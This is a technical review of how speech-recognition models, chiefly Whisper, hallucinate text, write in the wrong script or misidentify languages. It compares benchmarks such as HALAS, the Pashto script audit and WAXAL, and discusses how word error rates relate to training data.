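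Koenecke and colleagues judged 38 percent of these hallucinations to be harmful, which amounts to roughly one transcript in 260. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) lists the three types of harm: perpetuating violence, making inaccurate associations and implying false authority. Hallucinations were more frequent for speakers with longer stretches without speech, so transcripts of people with aphasia were more likely to include words they had not said.

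More than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers told the Associated Press that Whisper tends to make up text, according to an October 2024 report (Fortune, 2024).

The 1 percent figure applies to particular recordings and versions of the software. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) introduced a version of Whisper modified for verbatim transcripts and tested it on the same recordings. The model produced no harmful hallucinations on the ones that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, but it got stuck in loops on ten.

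### HALAS and the case for human labels

HALAS is the most careful attempt so far to hand-label hallucinations in ordinary speech. Barański and colleagues began with 119 hours of English-language earnings calls, in which company executives discuss financial results. The speakers come from 27 countries.

The researchers ran seven models on 57,390 segments of these calls and measured how much the transcripts of each segment differed. They gave the segments whose transcripts differed most to ten paid annotators. Two annotators independently listened to each clip and marked the hallucinated words in all seven transcripts, and a third settled disagreements. The first two annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The final dataset has 3,611 clips.

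| Model | Clips with a hallucination | Clips with a loop | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4 percent | 0.6 percent | 41.1 percent |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 23.8 percent | 0.5 percent | 31.5 percent |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 29.4 percent | 0.9 percent | 37.3 percent |
| Canary-1B-Flash (NVIDIA) | 30.4 percent | 3.1 percent | 110.5 percent |
| Canary-1B (NVIDIA) | 33.6 percent | 0.9 percent | 48.5 percent |
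| Parakeet-TDT version 2 (NVIDIA) | 33.7 percent | 0.2 percent | 42.9 percent |
| Whisper-large-v2 | 43.8 percent | 1.3 percent | 74.2 percent |

These rates are high because the researchers chose clips for their difficulty, and they warn against treating the rates as real-world frequencies. The comparison between models is more useful. Canary-1B-Flash was the only model with a WER above 100 percent, yet it hallucinated in fewer clips than Parakeet, whose WER was less than half as high. Canary-1B-Flash also looped most often, and a few very long loops could account for much of its WER.

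Most of the hallucinations were short, common phrases. On average, a model's ten most frequent phrases made up 55 percent of its hallucinations, and every model produced "you", "okay" and "thank you". Many of these phrases do little harm, but GPT-4o mini rated more than a quarter of every model's hallucinations as severe.

Human labels also have weaknesses. The annotators often found errors in the reference transcripts supplied with the calls, which someone then had to correct. For 14 percent of the examples, the final annotator couldn't clearly make out what the speaker had said. The method requires people who understand the language well to listen to every clip.

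### Automatic detection

One way to detect hallucinations is to measure how far the output's meaning is from that of the reference. Software converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and then compares the lists. Atwany and colleagues tested a rule proposed by Frieske and Shi that combines this similarity in meaning with WER and a measure of fluency. The rule missed all five hallucinations among the six examples they print, including one where the output was "Thank you" and the reference was "ripped ocean jumper".

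Over 500 transcripts, the agreement between the rule and a human annotator was 0.00, compared with 0.71 between two humans and 0.60 between a human and GPT-4o mini. Atwany and colleagues call this "raw agreement", which would mean that the rule and the human disagreed on every transcript. The figure may instead be corrected for chance, in which case they agreed no more often than chance would predict.

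HALAS is a harder test for GPT-4o mini. The table below gives results for Whisper-large-v3. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that were real hallucinations, recall is the share of hallucinations it detected, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, comparing output and reference | 30.1 percent | 62.6 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, comparing output and reference | 50.0 percent | 35.7 percent | 41.6 percent |
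| Seven text measures combined | 48.7 percent | 64.3 percent | 55.4 percent |
| Signals from one decoder layer | 57.8 percent | 49.1 percent | 53.1 percent |
| Signals from three decoder layers | 53.9 percent | 58.5 percent | 56.1 percent |

Seven in ten of the hallucinations GPT-4o mini flagged were false positives. It compares two texts without hearing the audio, so it can't check whether an error was misheard or invented, and it can't detect a faulty reference. Part of the gap may also come from the definition. An extra "okay" has no phonetic correspondence with the audio, but a judge comparing meaning could reasonably ignore it.

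The seven text measures include WER, CER and the ratio between output and reference lengths. On its own, the length ratio was one of the two worst at detecting hallucinations. Given one transcript with a hallucination and one without, it would identify the hallucinated one at most 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. CER, one of the best measures, reached about 80 percent. A length check can catch the very long outputs behind a WER of 400 percent, but most hallucinations in HALAS were about as long as the speech they replaced.

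Models often hallucinate the same phrases, so software can detect hallucinations by searching for those phrases. Barański and colleagues (2025) collected 121,378 hallucinations that Whisper produced from non-speech audio. "Thank you" made up 24.8 percent of them and "thanks for watching" 10.3 percent. Others were credits for volunteer subtitle writers, which suggests that Whisper learned from video captions.

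The researchers then removed phrases that are common in ordinary English, because people really say them. The final list therefore omits "thank you", the most frequent hallucination. It also can't include outputs that occurred only once, as most of the 41,231 different outputs did.

Zolkepli merged this list with others into one of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On real recordings without a voice, 53.6 percent of large-v3's outputs matched a phrase exactly, compared with about a fifth on clips with speech from the same source. Zolkepli concludes that a list is useful only after another method has established that nobody is speaking.

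**Signals inside the model.** A detector can also use the values a model computes while it transcribes, without needing a reference transcript. The decoder methods in the table above work this way. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) also found usable signals in Whisper's encoder, most clearly in its later layers, but they studied hallucinations on non-speech audio.

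*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) examines attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. Some of this attention moves steadily through the recording as the model produces a correct transcription, but it tends to concentrate on the start of the audio when the model hallucinates.

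For Voxtral-3B, a language model that accepts audio, a detector based on such patterns reached an F1 of 64 percent on recordings from the European Parliament, compared with 42 percent for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty. But the detector transferred poorly to telephone conversations. With another model, Qwen-2-Audio, it flagged 67 percent of the clips when only 20.6 percent were labeled as containing hallucinations.

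The labels are also incomplete. Waldendorf and colleagues marked 1,950 transcripts by hand and used them to set a threshold for labelling the rest automatically. Almost everything above the threshold was a hallucination, but only 44.3 percent of the hallucinations that humans had found were above it. The scores therefore measure how well the detector finds the more blatant hallucinations in four large European languages.

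### Distribution shift

Atwany and colleagues used GPT-4o mini's labels to study when models hallucinate. They defined the hallucination error rate (HER) as the share of clips whose transcript contains a hallucination, and measured it for 20 models on up to 1,000 clips from each of about a dozen English test sets.

| Test set | WER of Whisper-large-v3 | HER of Whisper-large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 2.2 percent | 0.3 percent |
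| Mock medical consultations | 19.2 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Supreme Court recordings | 18.8 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Smartphone recordings made at home | 32.4 percent | 15.8 percent |
| Air traffic control | 65.3 percent | 17.6 percent |
| Audio altered to fool the models | 33.3 percent | 49.8 percent |

The medical and court recordings have nearly the same WER, but GPT-4o mini found more than three times as many hallucinations in the court transcripts. The WER for air traffic control is misleadingly high because models often output digits where the reference transcripts spell out numbers.

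The researchers then tested whether hallucinations increase with distribution shift, the difference between the data a model knows and the data it receives. They took audiobooks as the familiar case and calculated each test set's distance from them:

CMD = (1/L) · Σ ‖E[hₗˢ] − E[hₗᵗ]‖²

CMD stands for central moment discrepancy. The sum runs over the network's L layers. E[hₗˢ] is the average of the numbers that layer l computes for the audiobooks, and E[hₗᵗ] is the same average for the other test set. The shift is larger when these averages are further apart.

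The rise in HER relative to the audiobooks correlated with this distance at 0.91, slightly stronger than the correlation for WER. This fits the idea that models hallucinate more text when the audio is unfamiliar. But the correlation rests on few data points, and test sets far from audiobooks also tend to be noisier and harder.

GPT-4o mini may also have labelled garbled text as hallucination, despite its instructions, which would inflate the HER. HuBERT scored an HER of 100 percent on the altered audio, but it is an encoder-only model, with no decoder that generates text, and such models usually produce misspelled fragments when they fail.

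Atwany and colleagues tested the correlation only in English. It might also hold for Pashto or Malagasy, because a language with little training data is unfamiliar to a model too. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has fully explored how well language models judge hallucinations in low-resource settings.

### How the choice of count changes the rate

Rates for audio without speech should be easier to compare, because the right answer is always an empty transcript. Yet published figures for Whisper-large-v3 run from 40 to 100 percent:

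| Study | Audio | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues (2025) | 301,317 clips of sounds, noise and silence | a letter or digit | 40.3 percent |
| Aparin and colleagues | a test set of non-speech audio | a hallucinated transcript | 86.9 percent |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | a word | 61.9 percent |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | any output | 100 percent |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 clips of everyday sounds | a word | 89.9 percent |
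| Zolkepli | 1,168 clips of everyday sounds | any output | 100 percent |
| Zolkepli | 600 clips of music | a word | 97.0 percent |
| Zolkepli | 600 clips of music | any output | 100 percent |

For room tone, the two counts differ by 16 clips on which large-v3 wrote only punctuation. A reader would hardly notice a stray full stop, but a program that responds to any text might react to it. The largest ratio between the two counts for any of the benchmark's five models is 1.8, which doesn't support Zolkepli's claim that the choice of count can change a model's rate more than tenfold.

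The choice of audio matters at least as much. Zolkepli admits that the music may contain singing, in which case some of the transcribed words would be legitimate. The room-tone rate is based on only 42 clips, so a single clip changes it by 2.4 percentage points. The benchmark also includes clips of repeated speech to test for loops.

Clip length has a large effect on the hallucination rate. Barański and colleagues (2025) cut or joined 200 recordings to fixed lengths. Large-v3 hallucinated on 52.1 percent of the one-second clips, 11.6 percent of the ten-second clips and 62.3 percent of the 30-second clips. The same sound often led to different text at different lengths.

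The language setting may explain some of the gap between Zolkepli's rates and those of Barański and colleagues. Barański and colleagues set the language to English, while Zolkepli had Whisper detect it automatically. Both studies ran Whisper without retries.

The way recordings are selected can also determine the result. Zolkepli collected real recordings without a voice by running large-v3 and keeping the ones on which it wrote words. Zolkepli reports that OpenAI's models wrote words on all of 4,421 such recordings, but large-v3's rate could hardly have been lower, so the result is informative only for the other models.

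For speech, the hallucination rate also depends on how much audio counts as one case. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of 16 transcripts, or 25 percent. Each transcript covered a whole conversation, so the rate per sentence could be far lower. Whisper added a subtitle credit at the end of one conversation. In another, it inserted a sentence about "my wife, whom I loved so much" into a woman's account of her mother's death.

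### What Whisper wrote for Malagasy

Far less evidence exists for languages that Whisper barely knows. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *WAXAL*, provide some of the most detailed. They recorded people in 19 African languages describing pictures in their own words, then ran Whisper-large-v3 and let it detect the language. On Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, its WER was 134 percent. They sorted the transcripts of 2,290 clips into five categories:

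| Category | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (gibberish or wrong content) | 1,758 | 76.8 percent |
| Wrong script | 377 | 16.5 percent |
| Short or cut off | 81 | 3.5 percent |
| Repetition | 38 | 1.7 percent |
| High WER in the correct script | 36 | 1.6 percent |

Repetition loops were rare before any fine-tuning on Malagasy. The first category dominates, but it combines two kinds of output that the narrow definition separates, because gibberish isn't fluent and may even match the sounds in the audio.

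Some outputs are hallucinations by almost any definition. One speaker described a pretty young woman with short hair, and Whisper wrote, in English, "I am the one who has been given the power to do good", then started the sentence again.

Another example is harder to classify. The speaker described men in black uniforms who had been playing ball. Whisper transcribed this as an English self-introduction by somebody called Lela, from "Aminah, in the Banyanbani region". The introduction is invented, but the names resemble the Malagasy words. "Lela" is close to *lehilahy* ("man"), "Aminah" to *fanamiana* ("uniform") and "Banyanbani" to *ambony ambany* ("top and bottom"). Near the end, "Uru-Naman" resembles *ireo namana* ("the friends"). Whisper seems to have captured many of the sentence's sounds and turned them into an English story. HALAS annotators would presumably mark the story as hallucinated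 but might not mark the names.

Diack and colleagues don't state how they assigned the zero-shot transcripts to categories. For the fine-tuned model, they define a hallucination as a transcript with a WER above 90 percent. If they used the same threshold here, the category would include any transcript in which Whisper followed the sounds but misspelled nearly every word, as Whisper-small often did in Pashto. The Amharic results suggest that they did use it, because all 3,420 transcripts were classed as wrong script, hallucination or, in two cases, corrupted text, and none as merely inaccurate.

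In some languages, the CER can help distinguish hallucinated text from misrecognized speech. In Shona, large-v3 had a WER of 121 percent but a CER of only 38 percent, so most of the output must have followed the speech. In Malagasy, the CER was 77 percent, which unrelated text in the same alphabet could reach by chance.

The 76.8 percent is therefore a rate of failed transcripts in Latin script, and an unknown share of these are hallucinations in the strict sense. To measure that share, Malagasy speakers would have to listen to the clips and mark the invented words, as the HALAS annotators did for English.

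### Why English and silence are poor guides

Silent clips have no language, so results from them can't fill this gap or explain why the same model does well in one language and fails in another. In Zolkepli's tests, large-v3 had a CER of about 1 percent in Spanish and 181 percent in Amharic.

English results are also hard to transfer to low-resource languages. The typical hallucination in HALAS is a stray "okay" or "thank you" in an otherwise usable transcript. The Malagasy examples contain whole invented paragraphs, which a list of English stock phrases would miss.

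Researchers have only begun to build detection tools for other languages. *Lost in Speech* (2026) reports that there is little work on detecting hallucinations in speech, and even less for low-resource languages. It introduces a test in English, Russian and Kazakh, but the test uses hallucinations of controlled types and severity, which may differ from those Whisper produces by itself.

Language models may eventually be useful for judging transcripts. Diack and colleagues asked native speakers of Akan and Amharic to rate how well 99 transcripts preserved the meaning. The correlation between their ratings and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 0.74 for Akan and 0.68 for Amharic. The transcripts came from a different model that the researchers had fine-tuned on each language, so they were much better than Whisper's zero-shot output. A low score for meaning also doesn't distinguish an invented sentence from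 a badly misheard one.

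## Output in the wrong language or script

A transcript with no invented text can still be unreadable to people who speak the language. Whisper-small's Pashto output, for example, follows the sounds fairly well but lacks the letters that distinguish Pashto from Arabic and Persian. Researchers call this "script confusion" or "language switching", though some also use these labels for failures with different causes. A WER above 100 percent requires the output to have more words than the speech, and only some of these failures add words.

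### Four failures with similar names

If the user doesn't set the language token, Whisper may identify the wrong language. In *CamSpokenNLI*, Ebika (2026) ran large-v3 on 114 recordings of Cameroon Pidgin, a language whose vocabulary is mostly English. The model labelled 53 of them as Yoruba, 40 as Swahili and only nine as English.

Whisper can also write roughly the right sounds in another language's letters. Rahman (2026), in *Script collapse in multilingual ASR*, reports that Whisper large-v3 wrote the Pashto word for "boat", کښتۍ, as کختي in a sentence from FLEURS. Arabic and Persian lack two of the word's four letters, and the model replaced them with similar Arabic letters. The substitute script can also be unrelated to the correct one. Rahman quotes a Bengali sentence that Whisper-base wrote in Latin letters as "Jarmaneer on ek bekkara khabar".

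Whisper sometimes translates when it should transcribe. Peng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting the Hidden Talent of Web-Scale Speech Models for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, gave it English speech with the Russian language token and the transcription task token, and it produced a Russian translation, although OpenAI had trained it to translate only into English. They also found that it often translated sentences mixing Mandarin and English into just one of the two languages.

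The output may consist of meaningless characters. Azeemi and colleagues classed 58 percent of Whisper-medium's transcripts of Pashto speech from Common Voice as garbage, which included Khmer letters and invisible characters.

One clip can show several of these failures, since a wrong language token makes foreign letters or a translation more likely.

### Which failures add words

Replacing letters can make every word wrong, but it adds none unless the model also divides the words differently.

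A translation can have more or fewer words than the reference transcript, which affects its word error rate. The Malayalam sentence for "This is an example" has two words, so its four-word English translation would score 200 percent. A translation into a language that uses fewer, longer words would score at most 100 percent.

A wrong language token can change the text the decoder produces after it, though the token itself adds no words. When Ebika set the token to French for the Pidgin recordings, Whisper-base had a word error rate of 136.2 percent, compared with 80.3 percent when the token was English. The small and large-v3 models stayed just below 100 percent with the French token.

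Meaningless output can run the longest, because nothing in the speech limits its length. Figures from Azeemi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of its WER. Of Whisper-medium's Pashto transcripts, 58 percent were meaningless, 22 percent were in the wrong script, and the remaining 20 percent had a WER of about 97 percent. If the wrong-script transcripts had a WER of 100 percent and all the clips were about equally long, the meaningless transcripts must have averaged about 214 percent to produce the overall WER of 165.3 percent.

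A model can write in the correct script and still insert extra words. Whisper-tiny had a word error rate of 458 percent on Somali, although 99.2 percent of its characters were in the correct alphabet. Rahman attributes this error rate to repetition loops.

### The Pashto benchmark

The most detailed evidence on output in the wrong script comes from Rahman's study, which also reported the 461 percent figure. Rahman tested ten models on the 512 Pashto clips in FLEURS and 13,643 from Common Voice. The models were MMS, SeamlessM4T v2, a small CTC version of Omnilingual ASR and seven versions of Whisper.

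Rahman always set the language token to Pashto, so Whisper could not select the wrong one. Rahman used greedy decoding because OpenAI's usual retries can randomly give different results on each run. As a check, Rahman ran large-v3 with beam search on 100 clips, and its WER changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. This check is weak evidence about Whisper-medium, which failed in a different way.

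A program then sorted the FLEURS transcripts by script. It counted a transcript as Pashto if most of its characters were in Unicode's Arabic block and at least one was specific to Pashto. Other transcripts in Arabic letters went into a group for Arabic, Dari (the Persian of Afghanistan) and Urdu. The remaining groups were Latin, empty and indeterminate. A reader of Pashto checked 100 transcripts and agreed with the program on more than 98 percent of them.

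| Model | Pashto script (FLEURS) | FLEURS WER | Common Voice WER | FLEURS CER | Common Voice CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-tiny | 0.0 | 297.0 | 274.6 | 337.7 | 351.9 |
| Whisper-base | 0.0 | 118.2 | 171.4 | 142.7 | 141.6 |
| Whisper-small | 0.0 | 100.6 | 120.4 | 49.3 | 73.7 |
| Whisper-medium | 0.0 | 204.6 | 461.2 | 139.5 | 428.2 |
| Whisper-large-v2 | 0.0 | 95.7 | 107.2 | 54.2 | 78.6 |
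| Whisper-large-v3 | 0.8 | 89.8 | 95.4 | 35.1 | 44.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 0.2 | 91.8 | 110.2 | 40.8 | 81.6 |
| MMS | 95.1 | 43.8 | 62.3 | 16.3 | 26.6 |
| SeamlessM4T | 97.1 | 44.0 | 39.7 | 21.4 | 18.9 |
| Omnilingual ASR (CTC) | 93.8 | 48.0 | 45.1 | 18.1 | 16.1 |

All figures are percentages. The 0.8 percent for large-v3 amounts to about four transcripts out of 512.

Rahman writes that every Whisper model exceeded 100 percent WER on Common Voice, but the paper's table lists 95.4 percent for large-v3, and Rahman uses that figure again when comparing large-v3 with turbo. Rahman also writes that OpenAI's paper gave no WER for Pashto, but Radford and colleagues list six, from 92.7 to 119.4 percent. In both studies Whisper-medium did worse than Whisper-small, so a larger model does not always transcribe Pashto better.

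The Whisper models made different script errors on Pashto. Tiny used mainly Latin letters for 81.6 percent of the clips, and base did so for 56.2 percent. Small, large-v3 and turbo wrote Arabic script with no Pashto-specific letters in at least 97 percent of their transcripts. For medium, 59.6 percent of the transcripts were indeterminate, which fits the loops that Rahman found in its output.

MMS, SeamlessM4T and Omnilingual ASR all produced Pashto letters for more than 93 percent of the clips. Like Whisper, SeamlessM4T has an autoregressive decoder, so the decoder design alone doesn't explain Whisper's wrong letters.

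Large-v3 has a CER of 35.1 percent on FLEURS, so at least 64.9 percent of the reference characters were correct, and a Pashto reader could probably work out many of the words. Rahman's argument that a model writing Arabic script for Pashto audio "has not achieved ASR in any interpretable sense" is therefore too harsh on large-v3. It fits tiny and medium much better, since their CER is far above 100 percent.

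### Sindhi, Punjabi, Pashto and Urdu

Azeemi and colleagues also found wrong-script output in two languages neighbouring Pashto. They tested Whisper-medium, Whisper-large-v3, MMS and two sizes of SeamlessM4T on Urdu, Pashto, Sindhi and Punjabi, using both FLEURS and Common Voice. The first three languages use variants of the Arabic script. The Punjabi transcripts are in Gurmukhi, which is related to Hindi's Devanagari script.

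The Common Voice results were:

| Language | Whisper-medium: wrong script or garbage | Whisper-medium WER | Whisper-large-v3 WER | Best other model's WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | correct script | 35.4 percent | 21.2 percent | 17.1 percent |
| Punjabi | 95 percent | 104.7 percent | 85.3 percent | 28.6 percent |
| Pashto | 80 percent | 165.3 percent | 90.4 percent | 42.0 percent |
| Sindhi | 100 percent | 144.4 percent | 103.0 percent | 37.5 percent |

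Whisper-medium failed on all 40 Sindhi clips in the Common Voice test set, writing Devanagari for 63 percent of them and garbage for the other 37 percent. These percentages are imprecise because the sample is so small. On the 980 Sindhi clips in FLEURS, Whisper-medium's WER was still 109.9 percent.

If Whisper transcribes the sounds correctly but in the wrong script, converting the output letter by letter should fix it. Azeemi and colleagues tested this with software that converts Devanagari into Gurmukhi or into the Arabic script used for Sindhi.

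Converting the script lowered Whisper-medium's CER for Punjabi by 62.5 points and its WER from 104.7 to 79.7 percent. Much of the Punjabi output was therefore phonetically right, though the WER was still far worse than SeamlessM4T's 28.6 percent. For Sindhi, the CER fell by 33.4 points but the WER by only 7.6, to about 137 percent. Azeemi and colleagues say that script confusion drives Whisper's WER above 100 percent in three languages. Their test supports this for Punjabi, but most of Sindhi's excess over 100 percent remained after the conversion. That excess more likely came from the garbage output, which no conversion can repair.

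**Eleven kinds of error.** The study examined errors under 11 headings:

- wrong script
- acceptable spelling variants
- confusion between single characters
- names
- rare words
- clip length
- characters from other languages
- numerals
- the handling of words in Latin letters
- the mix of substitutions, deletions and insertions
- repetition

These headings overlap, so the WER can't be divided among them. For instance, Whisper-large-v3 got almost no names right except in Urdu, but Azeemi and colleagues attribute its failures on Sindhi and Punjabi names entirely to the wrong script.

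Some of the findings apply beyond Whisper. In the models' Sindhi output, 12 to 35 percent of the characters came from other languages, mainly Urdu. The models got 20 to 62 percent of rare words right, compared with 49 to 94 percent of common ones. The average WER was about 76 percent for clips of up to five words and 46 percent for clips of more than 20 words. One reason is that a single wrong word in a one-word clip gives a WER of 100 percent.

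### Why setting the language doesn't set the script

In the script-collapse study, Rahman tested ten models on ten languages in FLEURS, with Whisper's language token set correctly. The models were the same seven Whisper versions, MMS, SeamlessM4T and Gemma 4 E2B, a Google language model that accepts audio. In 21 of the 100 combinations of model and language, less than 10 percent of the characters were in the right script, and 20 of those 21 involved Whisper. Whisper small, medium and large-v2 wrote Somali in Arabic letters, although Somali has used the Latin alphabet since 1972. Even large-v3 transcribed 90 percent of the Malayalam clips mostly in Devanagari.

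The language token can't prevent this because it only shifts the decoder's probabilities and doesn't rule out any letters. It favours Pashto letters only if the model was trained on enough Pashto text with that token, and *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026) describes the language's presence in the training data as minimal. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) reports that Whisper-base could write the Pashto-specific letters after fine-tuning, so they aren't missing from its vocabulary.

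Language and script also seem to be partly separate inside the model. Shim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration*, used languages with two scripts, such as Serbian, which has both Latin and Cyrillic spelling. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They had Whisper transcribe the same clips in both scripts, placing some text in the desired script before the transcript as a hint.
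2. For each decoder layer, they averaged the internal values for each script and calculated the difference between the two averages.
3. While Whisper transcribed new clips, they added a scaled copy of this difference to the values in every layer.

A difference calculated from a single clip was enough to change the script of the output. The difference for Latin letters, taken from Serbian, also worked on Hindi and Russian, producing text that was 69 and 67 percent similar, respectively, to a standard Latin spelling, measured by character edits. The researchers also got Whisper to write Italian in Cyrillic, with 43 percent similarity.

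Whisper's decoder can write Italian in Cyrillic, so it doesn't tie each language firmly to one alphabet. Whisper has a token for the language but none for the script, so the script it uses depends on patterns learned in training. But Shim and colleagues worked mainly with languages that Whisper transcribes well, and did not test whether the same method fixes Pashto output.

The language token does control the script when the model learned strong output patterns for that language in training. With automatic language detection, 14 of large-v3's 114 transcripts of Cameroon Pidgin contained non-Latin letters. Setting the token to English largely removed them, according to Ebika.

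Gemma takes written instructions, so Rahman could name the script in the request. With a general request to transcribe, only 6.5 percent of the characters Gemma produced for Urdu were in the right script, and most of the output was in Devanagari. When the request named the language and its script, the share in the right script rose to 97.0 percent.

### When Whisper chooses the language itself

Another source of error arises when users don't set a language and Whisper has to identify it. Radford and colleagues found that Whisper identified the language correctly 64.5 percent of the time on FLEURS. Its training data lacked 20 of the FLEURS languages, which capped the score at 80.4 percent. But even on the 82 languages it had seen, the best model was right only 80.3 percent of the time.

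Some of the training labels were wrong too. The data included 9,000 hours labeled as Welsh speech with English translations, but most of it was English speech with English captions, because a language detector had misclassified the English audio as Welsh.

An earlier study that Rahman cites found that Whisper almost always misidentifies Pashto as another language. *Beyond WER* (2025), a study of Whisper's decoder, left out languages with a WER above 60 percent because the model often misidentified them.

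Ebika's recordings cover Cameroon Pidgin and Camfranglais, a mixture of French, English, Pidgin and local languages. Whisper has no language token for either, so English and French are the closest matches.

| Language setting | Pidgin, base | Pidgin, large-v3 | Camfranglais, base | Camfranglais, large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 91.8 percent | 80.6 percent | 90.1 percent | 64.9 percent |
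| English | 80.3 percent | 66.6 percent | 100.2 percent | 93.9 percent |
| French | 136.2 percent | 98.3 percent | 79.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

With the better setting, large-v3's WER fell by 14.0 points for Pidgin and 19.4 for Camfranglais, but more than two thirds of the original errors remained in each language. Ebika made up and spoke all the sentences, so the results reflect one voice. Neither language has a standard spelling, which inflates the WER.

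An accent can be enough to make Whisper choose the wrong language. Peng and colleagues tested it on conversations in Mandarin and English, with only those two languages to choose from. On English sentences from speakers in Singapore and Malaysia, the WER was 85.5 percent with automatic detection and 33.8 percent with the language token set to English. On another collection of speakers with Chinese accents, the two settings differed by only 0.3 points.

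Whisper was also detecting the language automatically when it wrote English paragraphs for Malagasy speech in tests by Diack and colleagues. Setting the language to Malagasy might have prevented some of this English output, but the Pashto results give little reason to expect an accurate Malagasy transcript instead.

### Reporting script fidelity beside WER

WER doesn't distinguish a wrong word in the right alphabet from a word in the wrong one. Rahman therefore proposes a separate measure, the script fidelity rate (SFR):

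SFR = characters in the expected script / all characters except spaces, punctuation and formatting codes

The SFR for a test set is the average over its clips, excluding clips with nothing to count. SFR needs no reference transcript, so a developer can also run it on everyday recordings. Rahman suggests investigating when the average falls below, for example, 80 percent.

The SFR can reveal changes that WER doesn't show. On Georgian, the SFR rose from 41 percent for large-v2 to 99.6 percent for large-v3, while both models had a WER above 68 percent. The SFR also helps explain the 287.4 percent WER that Manohar and colleagues measured for Whisper-small on Malayalam. In Rahman's test, that model's SFR on Malayalam was 0 percent, so its output was unusable even before counting the extra words.

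But a high SFR is weak evidence that a transcript is correct. Random letters and endlessly repeated phrases score 100 percent if they are in the right script. A correct transcript can lose points if it contains English words or, in languages such as Hindi, Western digits.

Languages that share a script are the biggest problem for SFR. Large-v3 has an SFR of about 100 percent on Pashto, but the stricter audit found Pashto script in only 0.8 percent of its transcripts. SFR accepts any letter in Unicode's Arabic block, including those of Arabic, Persian and Urdu. Its definition also names the special Pashto letters, but this doesn't change the score because they are in the same block.

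The stricter audit also passes any transcript with at least one Pashto letter, even if the model got all the others wrong. A correct Pashto phrase with none of these letters fails, because the program can't tell it from Dari. Such failures are probably rare in FLEURS, since 97.1 percent of SeamlessM4T's transcripts passed.

Automatic language detection can also be unreliable. Rahman ran a common text-based detector on Gemma's Pashto transcripts, and it labelled 99.2 percent of them as Persian because it doesn't support Pashto. For languages like Pashto, the letter check and the CER can identify the worst output, but distinguishing poor Pashto from Dari still requires someone who reads both.

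## How much training data each language had

Whisper-medium did very badly at transcribing Pashto, a task for which it had no training examples. Radford and colleagues list 63 hours of Pashto speech in the data OpenAI used to train the original Whisper models, all of it paired with English translations rather than Pashto transcripts.

Radford and colleagues' summary gives a total of 117,000 hours of transcribed speech in 96 languages other than English, but their breakdown lists only 74 languages. For another 24 languages with a language token, OpenAI had only speech with English translations. The amount of transcribed speech ranges from about six minutes for languages such as Lao and Burmese to 23,446 hours for Chinese.

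### Sixteen times the data for half the errors

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper's WER on each FLEURS language with the hours of transcribed training speech in that language. The squared correlation between the logarithms of the two was 0.83. They estimate that WER halves with every 16-fold increase in training data.

A straight line between two logarithms means that one quantity depends on a power of the other. If h is the number of hours and c a constant, then

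WER = c · h^(−b)

Multiplying the training hours h by 16 must halve the WER, so 16^(−b) = 1/2. Since 16 is 2⁴, b is 1/4, and the WER is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the hours.

Suppose a language has one hour of training data and a WER of 100 percent. Reducing the WER to 25 percent, a factor of four, would take 4⁴ = 256 times the data, or 256 hours. Reducing it by another factor of four, to 6.25 percent, would take 65,536 hours, more than OpenAI had for any language except English.

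Some pairs of languages fit the formula almost exactly. Whisper-large-v2 scored 38.2 percent on Icelandic, which had 16 hours. For Hungarian, with 379 hours, the formula then predicts 17.3 percent, and the actual score was 17.0. But languages with nearly equal amounts of data can also differ a lot:

| Language | Transcribed hours | WER of large-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | 11 | 15.7 percent |
| Hindi | 12 | 21.5 percent |
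| Kazakh | 12 | 37.7 percent |
| Armenian | 13 | 44.6 percent |

According to the formula, it would take 65 times as much data to get from Armenian's score to Bosnian's.

The relation also comes from comparing different languages, not from adding data to one of them. Radford and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of adding data when they trained medium-sized models on random subsets of the full dataset. Going from 3,405 to 54,486 hours, a 16-fold increase, lowered the average WER over the FLEURS languages from 92.4 to 36.4 percent, somewhat more than the halving the relation implies. Another 12.5-fold increase, to the full dataset, lowered it only to 29.2 percent, while the relation implies 19.4. They couldn't tell whether the models needed to be larger and trained longer to benefit from the extra data, or whether extra data was ceasing to help.

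The relationship between training data and WER can be just as irregular within a single language. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) reports results for Whisper fine-tuned on increasing amounts of Shona. The WER was 61.2 percent with one hour. With 50 hours it was 26.8 percent, fairly close to the 23.0 percent that the formula gives, but with 100 hours it rose to 30.9 percent.

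### The 13 languages above 100 percent

Whisper has language tokens for 82 of the FLEURS languages, and Radford and colleagues report large-v2's word error rate for all of them except Javanese. Thirteen of the 81 rates exceed 100 percent. The last column of the table gives the same model's BLEU score for translating the same recordings into English. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, and large-v2 gets 34.6 for German.

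| Language | WER | Transcribed hours | Hours with English translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sindhi | 156.5 percent | none | 46 | 5.7 |
| Amharic | 140.3 percent | none | 32 | 1.9 |
| Shona | 121.0 percent | none | 279 | 1.8 |
| Burmese | 115.7 percent | 0.1 | 59 | 0.4 |
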